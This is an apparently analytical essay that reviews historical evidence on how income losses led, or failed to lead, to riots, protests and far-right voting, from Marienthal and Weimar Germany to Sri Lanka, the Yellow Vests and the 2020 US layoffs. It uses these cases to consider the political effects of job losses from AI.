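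Benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI could work in a similar way. They might prevent unrest for as long as the government could afford them, but cutting them later might be more dangerous than never having paid them. The food-riot figures are less applicable to AI job losses in rich countries. Nearly all the post-2007 food riots that Lagi's group identified were in Africa and Asia, and in the poorest countries food often takes more than half of a household's income, whereas few families in rich countries have so little to spare.

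### Sri Lanka in 2022

Sri Lanka was the only country where mass protests over living costs brought down a government during the record food prices of 2022. Its troubles had started earlier. Gotabaya Rajapaksa won the presidency in November 2019 and cut taxes soon afterwards. The pandemic then stopped most tourism, a major source of foreign currency, but the government kept repaying its foreign debts. In the spring of 2021 Rajapaksa banned imports of chemical fertiliser with almost no notice. Farmers protested, the rice harvest fell sharply, and Sri Lanka, which had grown nearly all its own rice, had to import it. He lifted most of the ban that November, too late for the main growing season.

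By March 2022 Sri Lanka's government could no longer pay for enough fuel, cooking gas and medicine. People queued for hours or days, and power cuts lasted up to 13 hours. On 31 March a crowd gathered outside the president's private home. In April the government stopped paying its foreign debts, and protesters set up a camp on the seafront in Colombo. On 9 May government supporters attacked the camp. In response, other crowds burned the houses of ruling-party politicians, and the prime minister, the president's brother Mahinda, resigned. On 9 July thousands of people took over the president's official residence. Within a week he had fled the country and resigned.

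Food prices in Sri Lanka rose because the currency fell as well as because world prices rose. The rupee went from about 200 to the dollar in early March to about 360 in May, so imported food would have cost 80% more in rupees even if its dollar price had not changed. The FAO index started to fall in April, but food prices in Colombo kept rising, and in July they were about 90% higher than a year earlier. A forecaster who watched only the world index would have concluded that the risk was falling during the months when the government collapsed.

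The protesters also had no doubt about whom to blame, because members of one family had held the presidency, the premiership and the finance ministry, and the president himself had decided to impose the fertiliser ban. Rajapaksa had won a clear majority less than three years before, so people had not always regarded his rule as illegitimate. The shortages affected the middle class as well as the poor, since families with money still had to queue for petrol. Farmers, students, professionals and trade unions therefore shared a grievance.

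Food inflation peaked in September, two months after Rajapaksa resigned, but by then the protests were much smaller. His successor had sent troops to clear the protest camp in July, and a new rationing system had shortened the queues for fuel. It is hard to tell how much each of these reduced the protests, or how many people stayed at home because the man they blamed had gone.

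## Mass unemployment and unpaid wages in the 1930s and 1990s

Most historians of food riots start from a riot and look for its causes, so they learn little about places where people lost as much but did not riot. Researchers who studied mass unemployment and unpaid wages more often started from the loss, and some recorded how little unrest followed. The early 1930s are useful for studying income loss because food prices were falling, so households lost buying power mainly through lower earnings. In Russia and Eastern Europe in the 1990s, prices also rose steeply, so the effects of lost earnings and higher prices are harder to separate.

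### Marienthal

Marienthal was a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna that had grown up around a textile factory. The company closed its spinning mills in July 1929 and stopped the looms the following February. A few days later, workmen began to pull the buildings down.

Marienthal had most of what Charles Tilly thought a group needs to act. People lived side by side and had worked together. They had a trade union, branches of rival parties and more than a dozen clubs, and the whole workforce had joined a textile strike in 1925. Unemployment was also widespread, affecting about three-quarters of families, according to *The Marienthal Study* by AGSO, an Austrian archive for the history of sociology. In the earlier example of a town of 1,000 households, one household in ten lost an earner.

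Socialists at the time disagreed about whether long unemployment made people apathetic or revolutionary. The historian Nathan Marcus writes that Otto Bauer, leader of the Austrian Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to settle the question. The psychologist Paul Lazarsfeld directed a team that worked there from late 1931 to May 1932. Many of its members were socialists (Migrant Knowledge 2020), and *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey 2021) traces the study's origins to Austrian Marxism, so the team was probably not hoping to find apathy.

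The team wanted exact figures without making people feel watched, so every researcher took on a useful task. They collected about 200 pieces of clothing in Vienna and visited 100 families to ask what they needed. They ran a free clinic and a dressmaking course, and joined the political clubs. They also hid behind a window and timed people walking down the main street. By the end they had records on all 478 households, as well as 62 life histories and the meal records of 40 families.

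Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel report in *Marienthal* (1933) that household incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages. Relief shrank the longer a person was out of work and eventually stopped. One seven-year-old boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes.

The researchers sorted the hundred families they had visited into four groups. Sixteen were "unbroken", and still made plans and looked for work. Forty-eight were "resigned". They kept their homes and children in good order, but they expected nothing and had reduced their wants to fit their income. Eleven were in despair, and twenty-five had become apathetic and stopped taking care of anything.

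The study's best-known figure, that 70% of families were resigned, is an estimate for the whole village based on a sample of the hundred families most in need of help. Of these, 36 had broken down, and the researchers came to believe that no other family in the village had. That made broken families about 7% of all households. The researchers assumed that the other 93% split between unbroken and resigned in the same one-to-three ratio as in the sample, which gives 23% unbroken and 70% resigned.

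These shares are rough. Lazarsfeld admitted forty years later that the team had probably never had good sampling procedures and had devised the groups by intuition. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932), an early report, put the resigned at 47% of the population and the broken at 39%, much closer to the figures for the hundred neediest families. The unbroken were a minority in both versions. The early report also gives average monthly incomes of 34 schillings for the unbroken, 30 for the resigned and 23 for the broken. The poorest people in Marienthal were therefore the most withdrawn, the opposite of what one would expect if hardship simply led to revolt.

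### The decline of politics in the village

Between 1927 and 1931, the Social Democratic Party in Marienthal lost a third of its members, and the German nationalist athletic club lost half. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious daily paper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930. Money was not the main reason, because the parties had reduced their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing, and the paper cost the unemployed only four groschen a copy. A lighter paper with the same politics cost ten groschen and lost only 27% of its subscribers. Some of the decline may have come before the factory closed, since the figures start two years earlier. Some members had also moved away.

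The people who stayed active tended to have jobs. Of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers, only seven were unemployed. One of the group's officers gave up politics when he lost his job.

The Social Democrats' share of the vote in Marienthal hardly changed, from 80% in 1929 to 79% in 1932. Turnout stayed above 90%, but voting was compulsory, so high turnout is not evidence of interest in politics. The 1932 regional election campaign was heated in most of the country, but in Marienthal the only trouble was a few destroyed posters.

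Some people turned on their neighbours. In 1928 and 1929, the authorities received nine anonymous letters accusing villagers of working while drawing relief. In 1930 and 1931 they received 28, and 21 of those accusations were unfounded. Neighbours were also kind to each other, and one brought soup for the children next door. Jahoda and colleagues thought that the balance between solidarity and spite had not changed much.

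A protest in Marienthal could have won very little. The Gloucestershire crowds of 1766 could make a miller sell flour for less, but Marienthal's factory had closed, so its workers could not strike, and nobody nearby could reopen it. The company was still their landlord, but it had lowered the rents. Relief may also have met part of what people thought they were owed. One father of five blamed the government for the misery and concluded that it was only fair for the government to support him.

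Emigration may partly explain the calm. Sixty people had left since 1930, 47 of them under forty, and they were probably among the most energetic. Jahoda and colleagues noted that political hostility had eased in Marienthal while it was growing in Germany. They thought this was probably because everyone in the village, whatever their party, was in the same position, though they also wondered whether the Austrian temperament played a part.

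### Long slumps and the far right

de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, studied 171 elections in 28 countries, most of them European, between 1919 and 1939. They looked at votes for anti-system parties, which wanted to replace the system of government and not just the people in charge. On average, these parties' share of the vote rose from under 4% at the last election before the Depression to almost 11% at their best election after 1929. Choosing the best later result exaggerates the rise, so the comparison of growth and votes within each country is more informative.

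One or two bad years had no consistent effect on the fascist vote, but three bad years did. Where a fascist party already had some support, a fall of about 13 percentage points in growth over three years was associated with a rise of 1.75 percentage points in its vote. At that rate, Germany's slump between 1928 and 1932 would account for a rise of 4.7 points, but the actual rise was about 40 points, or 19 if two other right-wing parties are counted as fascist throughout.

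The effect depended heavily on a country's past. In countries that had not been democracies before 1914, a slump as deep as Germany's went with a rise of 7.8 points in the fascist vote. In countries that had been democracies, the fascist vote rose by less than 1.5 points on average after 1929, and economic growth made little difference to it. Fascists also gained much more in countries that had lost the First World War. This suggests that a similar loss of income from AI would do less damage to politics in an old democracy than in a new one, although voters in an old democracy may also have lost trust in it.

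Communists gained little from the Depression in most countries, and de Bromhead and colleagues found no link between their vote and economic growth. They attribute this to the parties' political strategies. In 1928 the Communist International told its member parties to treat social democrats as the main enemy, which ruled out alliances within the working class. Many social democrats were waiting for capitalism to collapse, while fascists promised that the state would intervene to improve people's lives.

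Voters in the 1930s turned to the far right only after several bad years, whereas Todd Smith found that spontaneous riots in African cities followed jumps in food prices within a month. If the first year of heavy job losses from AI passed quietly, forecasters could therefore infer little about later elections.

### How the unemployed voted in Germany

The Nazi vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932 as unemployment soared, but *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) found that the unemployed mostly did not vote for the Nazis. Because the ballot was secret, King and colleagues estimated how each occupational group voted from local election results and the make-up of each area's population. Most groups moved towards the Nazis by a similar amount, as is normal when a party is growing, so they looked for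 groups that differed from the national trend.

Unemployed people, and those at high risk of unemployment, were unusually likely to support the Communists and, in Protestant areas, to a lesser extent the Social Democrats. The Nazis did best among people whom the slump had hurt but who were unlikely to become unemployed: self-employed shopkeepers and professionals, domestic servants, and people working for their own families. In Catholic areas, many of the working poor stayed loyal to the Centre Party.

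King and colleagues explain this by people's interests. An unemployed factory worker needed relief, which left-wing parties defended. A shopkeeper whose customers had no money was poorer too, but he could not claim unemployment insurance and probably resented paying taxes for other people's benefits. The same division could arise with AI. A laid-off office worker may want higher benefits, while a freelance translator whose fees have collapsed may not qualify for any. They could vote for opposite parties even though both lost income to the same technology.

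These estimates rest on assumptions about how people in the same group voted in different places, and there is no survey from the time to test those assumptions against. But the estimates agree with other research on Germany, and they help explain why de Bromhead and colleagues found so little support for Communists across countries. The unemployed were a minority even in 1932, and much of the protest vote came from people who still had some work or a business.

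### Brüning's budget cuts

Heinrich Brüning, Germany's chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree, and people called him the "Hunger Chancellor". Between 1930 and 1932, real spending fell by 14% at the national level and by 8% in the states. In 1931 the government sharply restricted unemployment relief and excluded nearly everyone under 21, although it partly reversed the exclusion by the end of the year.

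*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the spending cuts helped the Nazis. It compared each German city of more than 50,000 inhabitants with itself across the four elections from 1930 to 1933. When a city's spending was one standard deviation lower, the Nazi vote was about 0.4 standard deviations higher, after allowing for unemployment and local economic activity. Cuts to health and welfare had the strongest link with the Nazi vote. Unemployment had no consistent link with the Nazi vote after allowing for the cuts.

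A city might have cut its spending because it was already in economic or political trouble. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, the share of each city's spending that came from the national government in 1929. When the national government reduced its transfers, the cities that relied on them most had to cut most, whatever their politicians wanted. This method gives a slightly larger effect than the simple comparison. It would mislead if cities that relied more on transfers were more likely to turn to the Nazis for some other reason, but they did not differ noticeably from other cities in religion or unemployment.

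Galofré-Vilà and colleagues think the spending cuts increased the Nazi vote partly by causing suffering, because the Nazis gained more votes in cities where death rates rose. The evidence for this is weak. Controlling for death rates reduces the link between health spending and the Nazi vote by about a third, but they had death rates for only about half the cities, and in those cities the link was barely statistically significant even before they controlled for deaths.

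In a separate analysis of about a thousand districts, the Nazis also gained more where income tax rates rose more. They could also blame Brüning personally for the cuts. Hitler attacked him in an open letter in 1931, and soon after the fourth emergency decree he predicted in a pamphlet that it would "help my party to victory". The Nazi vote slipped to 33% in November 1932, after Brüning's successor had begun to relax the cuts, although the economy was also improving by then.

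### Spending cuts and unrest, 1919 to 2008

Voting is only one way people respond to economic hardship. Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and anarchy* (2020) counts the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the *New York Times* reported each year in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. In years when government spending was rising, countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents. The average was 2.7 when governments cut spending by more than 3% of national income, and about four when they cut it by 5% or more.

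Their statistical model separates the effect of the cuts from that of the slump. For a country of 10 million people, it predicts the following number of incidents a year:

| Spending cut, as a share of national income | Economy shrinks by 2% | Economy shrinks by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Going from a mild recession to a disastrous one adds about 0.16 incidents, while going from a small spending cut to a very large one adds about 0.6. Tax rises had no clear effect on unrest, although they did affect the Nazi vote. For the years after 1970, which have better figures, Ponticelli and Voth still found a link between cuts and unrest after controlling for changes in unemployment.

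Ponticelli and Voth also tried to isolate cuts that governments made for reasons unrelated to conditions at home. They used earlier budget changes in neighbouring countries, which governments tend to copy, as an instrumental variable, and left out neighbours that had had unrest of their own. This raised the estimated effect of a cut of 2.5% of national income about tenfold, from 0.16 extra incidents in the simple version to 1.7. They suggest that governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble, which would make the simple estimate too low. That may explain part of the difference, but a tenfold gap is hard to accept, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

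People often protested against planned cuts before they felt the loss. In France, most of the protests against Prime Minister Alain Juppé's 1995 budget plan came in the weeks after he presented it to parliament. In Italy, people protested in October and November 1994 against cuts that would not take effect until 1995. The French strikers were mainly civil servants and public utility workers. They had unions and, unlike the unemployed men of Marienthal, they had jobs. Their protests fit Tilly's view that people mobilise to defend an established right.

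The unemployed could do the same when somebody threatened their relief. In January 1935 the British government introduced new national rates that cut payments to many families. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in south Wales, and a crowd in Merthyr Tydfil wrecked the relief office. The government restored the old rates within weeks. These people had been out of work for years without a comparable outburst. The cut was a new loss, an official was responsible for it, and the government could meet the protesters' demand at once.

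Ponticelli and Voth found the link between budget cuts and unrest only in democracies, perhaps because autocracies suppress protest more. Hendrix and Haggard found a similar pattern for world food prices. So we should not expect the old democracies, which resisted fascism best in the 1930s, to avoid demonstrations and strikes.

### Eastern Europe after communism

There was little violence in Eastern Europe after the end of communism, even though output fell further in most of the region than it had in Latin America. Many observers had expected riots like those that economic reform had set off in Latin America. In Venezuela in February 1989, for example, a rise in bus fares led to days of looting, and the security forces killed several hundred people.

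The political scientist Béla Greskovits compared the two regions in *The Political Economy of Protest and Patience* (1998). He argued that communism had left behind societies in which riots were unlikely. Incomes were more equal than in Latin America, fewer people were desperately poor, and the population was older and less concentrated in the slums of huge cities. Instead of rioting, people could also earn money in the informal economy or vote against the government. Voters in Poland in 1993 and Hungary in 1994 returned former communists to power.

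The two regions differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference prevented unrest. East Europeans did sometimes protest. In October 1990, after the Hungarian government abruptly raised the price of petrol, taxi drivers blocked roads and bridges across the country for three days and forced the government to compromise. Like the riots in Venezuela, the blockade was a response to a price increase that the government had just imposed on everyone.

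Albania is the most serious exception. Around two-thirds of Albanians had put money into pyramid schemes, which paid earlier investors with new deposits and collapsed in early 1997. Many people blamed the government for tolerating the schemes. Crowds looted army depots, the government lost control of much of the country, and about 2,000 people died. Albanians had lost savings rather than wages, but the case shows how violent the response to a financial loss can be when it reaches most households within weeks and people believe the government allowed it.

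### Job losses with generous relief in East Germany

East Germany had much better relief than its neighbours. After reunification in 1990, the Treuhand agency sold or closed the state's firms, and employment collapsed. Transfers from the West had passed €1.2 trillion by 2004, and about half went on social benefits such as pensions and unemployment pay. London notes in his comparison with AI that the typical East German's disposable income settled at about 85% of the western level.

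Even so, tens of thousands marched in Leipzig in spring 1991, and in 1993 potash miners at Bischofferode went on hunger strike against the closure of their mine, which they believed would benefit a western competitor. But most of the response came in elections. The vote for the successor to the old communist party rose from 11% to 20%, and London cites research that attributes this to the privatisations. In the 2024 European elections, the far-right Alternative for Germany came first in the East with almost 30%, but after more than thirty years, immigration and other causes must account for some of that result.

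Relief replaced about a quarter of normal wages in Marienthal and far more in East Germany. Neither place had a revolt, so the comparison gives no reason to think that generous benefits explain why some places stay quiet and others turn violent, although they clearly made a great difference to how people lived. It also suggests that benefits do not stop people from turning against the established parties.

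### Unpaid wages in Russia

Russian workers in the 1990s often kept their jobs but did not get paid. By late 1998, employers owed about two-thirds of them wages, often for several months. The loss was large, and employers had plainly breached a duty, since the workers had done the work. Yet strikes were limited. In 1997, the year with the most strikers, official figures recorded fewer than a million in a workforce of more than 60 million, and many of the strikers were teachers.

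In 1998, Debra Javeline asked 2,026 Russian adults whom they held responsible for unpaid wages. She reported in *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003) that people who could name a specific culprit, or somebody who could solve the problem, protested more than people who could not.

Workers found it hard to identify who was to blame for their unpaid wages. A factory manager would say that his customers had not paid him. If the customer was a state body, it blamed the regional government, which blamed the federal government for not sending the money. The federal government blamed firms and regions for not paying their taxes. Some managers also used wage money for themselves, and an ordinary worker could not tell which explanation was true. Javeline argues that people in this position do not know where to direct a protest or whether it could achieve anything, so even a severe grievance may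 not lead to one.

A single survey cannot rule out that protesting shaped whom people blamed, rather than the reverse. People who went to a rally heard speakers say who was at fault, and a good union organiser could both persuade workers whom to blame and organise the protest. The political scientist Graeme Robertson later found that strikes in Russia were more common where a regional governor was on bad terms with the Kremlin, so some protests reflected bargaining among the powerful. Workers also had practical reasons not to protest. Many grew some of their own food, depended on their employer for housing or other benefits, and feared they would never receive their unpaid wages if they left.

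Coal miners were an exception. In May 1998 they blocked the Trans-Siberian Railway and other lines to demand their back pay, and the government sent ministers to negotiate. The miners worked together, they could do expensive damage to the economy, and they agreed that Moscow should pay. A worker who lost income to AI might instead face a chain of excuses like the one that confused other Russians. The employer would blame its competitors, the competitors would blame their customers, and the developer would blame the employer who bought the system.

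### Layoffs from China's state firms

Chinese state firms had offered lifetime jobs with housing, medical care and a pension, known as the "iron rice bowl". From the mid-1990s the government closed, merged or sold many of these firms. By its own count, they laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003. Most of these workers did not join a large protest, but there were thousands of smaller ones, especially in the old industrial cities of the north-east.

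In *Subsistence Crises, Managerial Corruption and Labour Protests in China* (2000), the political scientist Feng Chen argued that factory workers were most likely to protest when they could no longer meet their basic needs, because the firm had stopped paying wages or pensions, and also believed that corrupt managers had ruined the firm. Many people who had lost their jobs but could still get by did not protest. Where workers went unpaid while the director had a new car and a new flat, they could see who had gained and why the gain was wrong.

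Chen's explanation resembles E. P. Thompson's account of English food riots, with the factory director in place of the rule-breaking miller. It also has the same weakness, a lack of comparison cases. Chen studied cases of protest without a matching set of equally poor factories where the managers were honest. Workers who were already angry may have looked harder for corruption, and many state firms had plenty of it.

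The authorities' first response was usually money. From 1998, laid-off workers could join re-employment centres that paid a basic allowance for up to three years, and many older workers retired early on a pension. When a crowd blocked a road or railway, local officials often found enough cash to pay part of what the firm owed. This taught workers that disruptive protests could get them money, but it also kept each dispute inside one factory, because workers at neighbouring factories had different employers and were owed different sums. New jobs in private firms also helped, at least for younger workers.

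Officials treated protesters who organised across factories much more harshly. In March 2002, workers from a bankrupt metal plant in the north-eastern city of Liaoyang marched against corrupt managers and officials, and people from other factories joined them until the crowd reached tens of thousands. The authorities paid some of the back wages and prosecuted the plant's former director. They also arrested the protest's leaders, and in 2003 a court sentenced two of them, Yao Fuxin and Xiao Yunliang, to seven and four years in prison for subversion.

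## Robots, fuel taxes and pandemic layoffs in rich democracies

Workers in rich democracies have protections that most people in the earlier cases lacked, including the vote, unemployment insurance and often some savings. Industrial robots gradually took over factory work in these countries from the 1990s. In 2018 a fuel tax set off the Yellow Vest protests in France, and in April 2020 the pandemic ended more than 20 million American jobs in a month.

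### Robots and the 2016 US election

Nobody records which worker lost a job to which robot, so researchers estimate how exposed each place was. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets. For each industry, they took the national increase in robots per thousand workers between 2011 and 2015. They multiplied it by the share of local workers in that industry in 2011, and added up the results:

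exposure = sum over industries of (local share of workers × national increase in robots per thousand workers)

Suppose carmakers added 20 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any. A district with 10% of its workers in car plants would have an exposure of 2, and one with 1% would have 0.2. The measure assumes that local plants bought robots at the national rate, and it leaves out software.

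Frey and colleagues then measured how far each county moved towards the Republicans between 2012 and 2016. The Republican share of the two-party vote rose by 1.3 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots (0.99) than in one at the 25th (0.33). Adjusting for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states reduces the gap to about 0.4 points.

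They also used each area's mix of industries in 1980 as an instrumental variable, because recent local troubles could not have affected it. This gives an estimate of about 0.9 points. But places that already depended on heavy industry in 1980 had been through decades of plant closures and union decline, which may have made them more open to Trump regardless of robots. A second instrument, based on robots in ten European countries, is too weak to help once they add all their controls (its F statistic is 1.0).

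Frey and colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 election if robot exposure had hardly grown beforehand. The result depends on Pennsylvania, which Clinton wins by 0.01% of the vote, or roughly 600 people, when they cut the growth in exposure by 95%. When they cut it by 75%, Trump keeps Pennsylvania and wins the election. If the true effect were closer to the 0.4-point estimate, only Michigan would have switched to Clinton. Robots probably helped Trump a little, but the election was so close that many other things could have decided it.

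County results also cannot show who changed their vote. In Germany in the early 1930s, the unemployed mostly did not vote for the Nazis, although the slump helped the party grow. Similarly, job losses among factory workers could have helped Trump even if those workers mostly did not vote for him.

### Robots and the radical right in Europe

In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 14 West European countries between 1993 and 2016, first by district and then by person. At the district level, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure over the two years before an election raised the radical-right vote, which averaged 5.7%, by 1.8 percentage points. As an instrument for exposure, they used the spread of robots through the same industries in other countries, which a district's voters could hardly have influenced.

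Measuring one person's exposure is harder. A man who lost a job in a car plant and now cleans a fast-food restaurant has an occupation that robots barely threaten, yet he is the kind of person the research is about. Anelli and colleagues therefore ignored people's current jobs and used labour surveys from the early 1990s to estimate how likely someone of the same age, sex, education and region would have been to hold each job before the robots came. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do that job, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the national growth in robots.

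This example applies their method to invented numbers. If a man has a 40% chance of having been a machine operator (score 0.9) and a 60% chance of having had a job with a score of 0.3, his vulnerability is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. If his country's stock of robots grew by 20% in two years, his exposure is 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.108.

Among about 98,000 voters, one standard deviation more exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. With a different exposure score, based on what workers expected technology to do to jobs, the increase was 1.3 points. A later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), covers 13 countries and reaches the same conclusion. Bocconi University, the researchers' employer, reports that support for the radical right was 3.5 points higher among voters at the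 75th percentile of exposure than among those at the 25th, compared with average support of around 5%.

The individual measure of exposure depends on age, sex and education, which is a weakness because less educated men may have moved to the radical right in these years for reasons unrelated to robots, such as immigration. When Anelli and colleagues controlled for voters' social class and values, the effect fell from 2.8 points to about 2.1. They point out that economic insecurity can itself change people's values, so this check may remove some of the real effect. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, but its size depends considerably on how they measure exposure.

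Left-wing parties gained nothing, and the mainstream left lost votes, even though other research finds that workers at risk of automation want more redistribution. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer believed promises of compensation from governments short of money, and that the decline of unions had weakened factory workers' ties to the left. People more exposed to automation were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. Their resignation was similar to that in Marienthal but milder, and they still had a party to turn to.

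These two groups of researchers studied votes rather than protests, so their results cannot show whether robots caused unrest. Robots spread over decades, as threshing machines had, but there was no wave of attacks on them comparable to the attacks on threshing machines by the labourers of 1830, most of whom could not vote.

Benefits did not prevent the move to the right in Europe's welfare states. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For*, looks for an explanation in what people get from a job besides pay. In a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for the money. A fifth would keep working even if offered 120% of their salary to stop. Workers who cared mostly about pay were the most in favour of both redistribution and tearing down existing political institutions. But expecting AI to harm jobs in their industry was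 associated with a steeper rise in political pessimism among those who worked for purpose, companionship or status than among those who worked mostly for pay.

Julian Jacobs works partly at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. His respondents answered hypothetical questions, and he cannot tell whether fear of AI makes people gloomy about politics or the other way around. The survey suggests a plausible reason why money alone might not be enough, but it does not test how people vote after losing a job.

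### Blaming trade and immigrants

Robots could change how people vote without voters knowing that robots were responsible. *Misattributed blame* (Wu, 2021) reports that three of the 3,650 answers about the most important problem facing the country in the 2016 American National Election Studies survey mentioned automation or technology.

Nicole Wu scored each worker in that survey from 0 to 1 on how likely computers were to take over their occupation. After allowing for education, income, party and attitudes to other ethnic groups, a worker at the top of the scale had about 58% higher odds of giving a more restrictive answer on immigration than one at the bottom, and about 38% higher odds of being more opposed to trade agreements. She found a similar pattern among workers in services that firms cannot supply from abroad. Imports do not threaten those jobs, so these workers' opposition to trade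 is hard to explain as self-interest.

This is a correlation, and people in easily automated jobs may differ from others in ways she did not measure. But Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) found something similar in an experiment that showed people news stories about job losses with different causes. Demand for protection from imports rose even when the cause was technology. They note that technology has eliminated far more American factory jobs than imports have, though most of the political opposition is to trade.

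Correcting the mistake does not seem to change people's politics. In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told some Americans about the threat that automation posed to jobs and compared them with others who had not read about it. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), the information made people more worried, but it did not change their views on immigration or trade or make them more likely to support retraining. Klement's *When in doubt, blame the immigrants* reports that in one of the studies, people's estimates of their own chance of losing their job rose 22%. It also reports an 8% rise in support for cutting immigration, but it gives no margin of error, and Zhang herself found no change in policy preferences.

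Other experiments have had different results. Naked Capitalism's *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes one in which workers who came to fear automation wanted higher taxes and more redistribution, and planned to join a union rather than learn new skills. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings about automation, which reassured them on the whole. How the findings changed what people wanted from government depended on their prior beliefs, and some people's views shifted in opposite directions. Such shifts could cancel out to an average effect of zero, like the one Zhang found.

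*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that workers who worried about technology wanted the government to slow it down, but were not noticeably more supportive of compensation. Most people in the survey still viewed new technology at work favorably and did not want to slow it down.

Reading about automation is different from losing a wage to it, so Zhang's result is weak evidence about how people would react to actual losses. It is better evidence that explaining the cause of job losses would not protect immigrants from blame. In 2016, many prominent American politicians campaigned against imports but none against robots. People may find AI easier to blame than factory robots, because its makers are well known and employers announce that they are using it.

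### The Yellow Vests

In 2018 the French government raised the tax on diesel by 7.6 cents a litre, partly to reduce carbon emissions, and planned to add another 6.5 cents in January 2019. Oil had also become more expensive, and by the autumn diesel cost about 23% more than a year earlier. A petition against the tax spread online. People then posted videos urging drivers to block the roads on 17 November and to wear the yellow safety vests that French law requires them to carry in their cars.

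The loss was small compared with those in the earlier cases. A commuter who used 100 litres of diesel a month was paying about €28 more a month than a year earlier, and the tax rise planned for January would have added another €6.50. But people who drove to work could not easily avoid the expense, every filling station displayed the price, and the planned tax rise was clearly the government's decision. In these respects the fuel tax was more like a rise in the price of bread than a layoff.

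About 287,000 people joined the Yellow Vest protests on the first day, and around three million took part over the whole movement, according to Weinberg's *U.S. AI-labor protests could eventually resemble the French Yellow-Vest protests*, which takes most of its figures from Wikipedia. He cites an academic survey in which 47% of the protesters had never demonstrated before and their median income was about 30% below the national median. They had no recognised leaders and came from the left, the right and neither. At the movement's height, 75% of the public supported it. Charles Tilly would have expected little from people with so few ties to a union or party, but Facebook groups and daily contact at the roadblocks soon gave them some organisation.

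The protesters occupied roundabouts and toll booths, and destroyed speed cameras across the country. In Paris, crowds smashed shops in the richest districts and vandalised the Arc de Triomphe. Many protesters were also angry about a tax cut a year earlier, when President Emmanuel Macron replaced the general wealth tax with a much narrower tax on property. His opponents called him the president of the rich. The protesters could therefore see who had gained while they paid more, even though the wealthy had not received the fuel-tax money directly.

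At least a dozen people died, many of them in road accidents at the blockades. Five people lost a hand to police grenades, and 23 reportedly lost the sight of an eye.

The government dropped the January tax rise within three weeks. On 10 December Macron promised workers on the minimum wage another €100 a month and cut taxes on overtime and smaller pensions. With later measures, the concessions came to about €17 billion, or 0.7% of France's annual output. He did not bring back the wealth tax. By 15 December the official count of protesters had fallen to 66,000, though cold weather and the approach of Christmas probably also kept some people at home. Smaller protests continued most weekends until the pandemic.

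The economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre later asked French people about a carbon tax that would return all its revenue to adults in equal payments. Most people on modest incomes would have gained, but a large majority of respondents rejected the tax, and most overestimated their losses. A government that promised to share the profits of AI might meet the same disbelief, especially if it promised this after the layoffs had started.

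The movement had much less success in elections. Yellow Vest lists together won less than 1% of the vote in the European elections of May 2019. Gabriel Weinberg thinks a similar movement could arise over AI. He cannot say what would trigger it, as the fuel tax did in France, but suggests a layoff announcement. An announcement by one company would affect only its own workers, whereas the fuel tax affected almost every driver in France on the same day.

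### The pandemic layoffs of 2020

Unemployment in the United States rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.7% in April, the highest rate since monthly records began in 1948. Jobs disappeared much faster than most forecasts suggest they will because of AI. In late March, Congress voted to send most adults up to $1,200 and to add $600 a week to all unemployment benefits until the end of July.

Congress chose $600 because it would raise the average benefit to about the average wage. Because everyone received the same supplement, low-paid workers did much better than others. In a state that normally paid half of a worker's wage, somebody who had earned $500 a week now received $850, a replacement rate of 170%, while somebody who had earned $1,200 broke even. The economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three-quarters of the workers who qualified for regular benefits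 could receive more than they had earned, with a median replacement rate of 145%. Total personal income rose by about 10% in April, although wages fell steeply. But many people waited weeks for their first payment, and immigrants without legal status received nothing.

There was no mass protest over lost jobs that spring. Some people demonstrated against the lockdowns, most famously at the Michigan state capitol, and some warehouse and delivery workers walked out over safety. Then on 25 May a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, by kneeling on his neck. Polls suggest that 15 to 26 million people joined the protests that followed, probably more than in any earlier American movement. The protesters' demands concerned racism and the police, not unemployment.

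By a simple count of protests, 2020 combined record relief with record unrest. Layoffs and closed schools may have given people more time to march. Annalí Casanueva Artís and colleagues tested related ideas by comparing counties that the virus hit early with others. They found that exposure to the pandemic led to Black Lives Matter protests in places that had never had one. They attributed this to people spending more time on social media, where they saw the video of George Floyd's death, and found little sign that free time was the reason. Their study did not measure the effect of relief.

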